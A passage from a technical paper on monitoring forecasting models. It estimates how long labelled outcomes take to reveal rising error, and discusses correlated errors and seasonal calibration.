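In forecasting, every prediction eventually receives a true output with little extra effort. A 12-hour humidity forecast produces two labelled cases a day. If its errors vary in the same proportion as the braking network's, the earlier formula gives about 10 days to detect a 50% rise in average error and about 50 days to detect a 20% rise. WATCH's delays of 116 to 190 cases under the strict guarantee would be roughly two to three months. True outputs are therefore good for detecting lasting changes in a forecasting model. Stopping the first bad forecast still requires a detector that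 scores x and ŷ, because the true output arrives too late.

These figures assume independent errors, but a weather pattern that causes a large error in one forecast often does the same in the next. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, and the correlation halves with every further step, a long series contains a third as much information about the average error as the same number of independent errors. Detecting the 20% rise would then take about 150 days. The 16,384 errors in a 128 × 128 map are also strongly correlated, so one map provides far less information than 16,384 independent errors would.

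If a model always makes larger errors in summer, a monitor calibrated in winter will raise an alarm every summer. Comparing the errors with those from the same season avoids this but requires at least a year of past forecasts.
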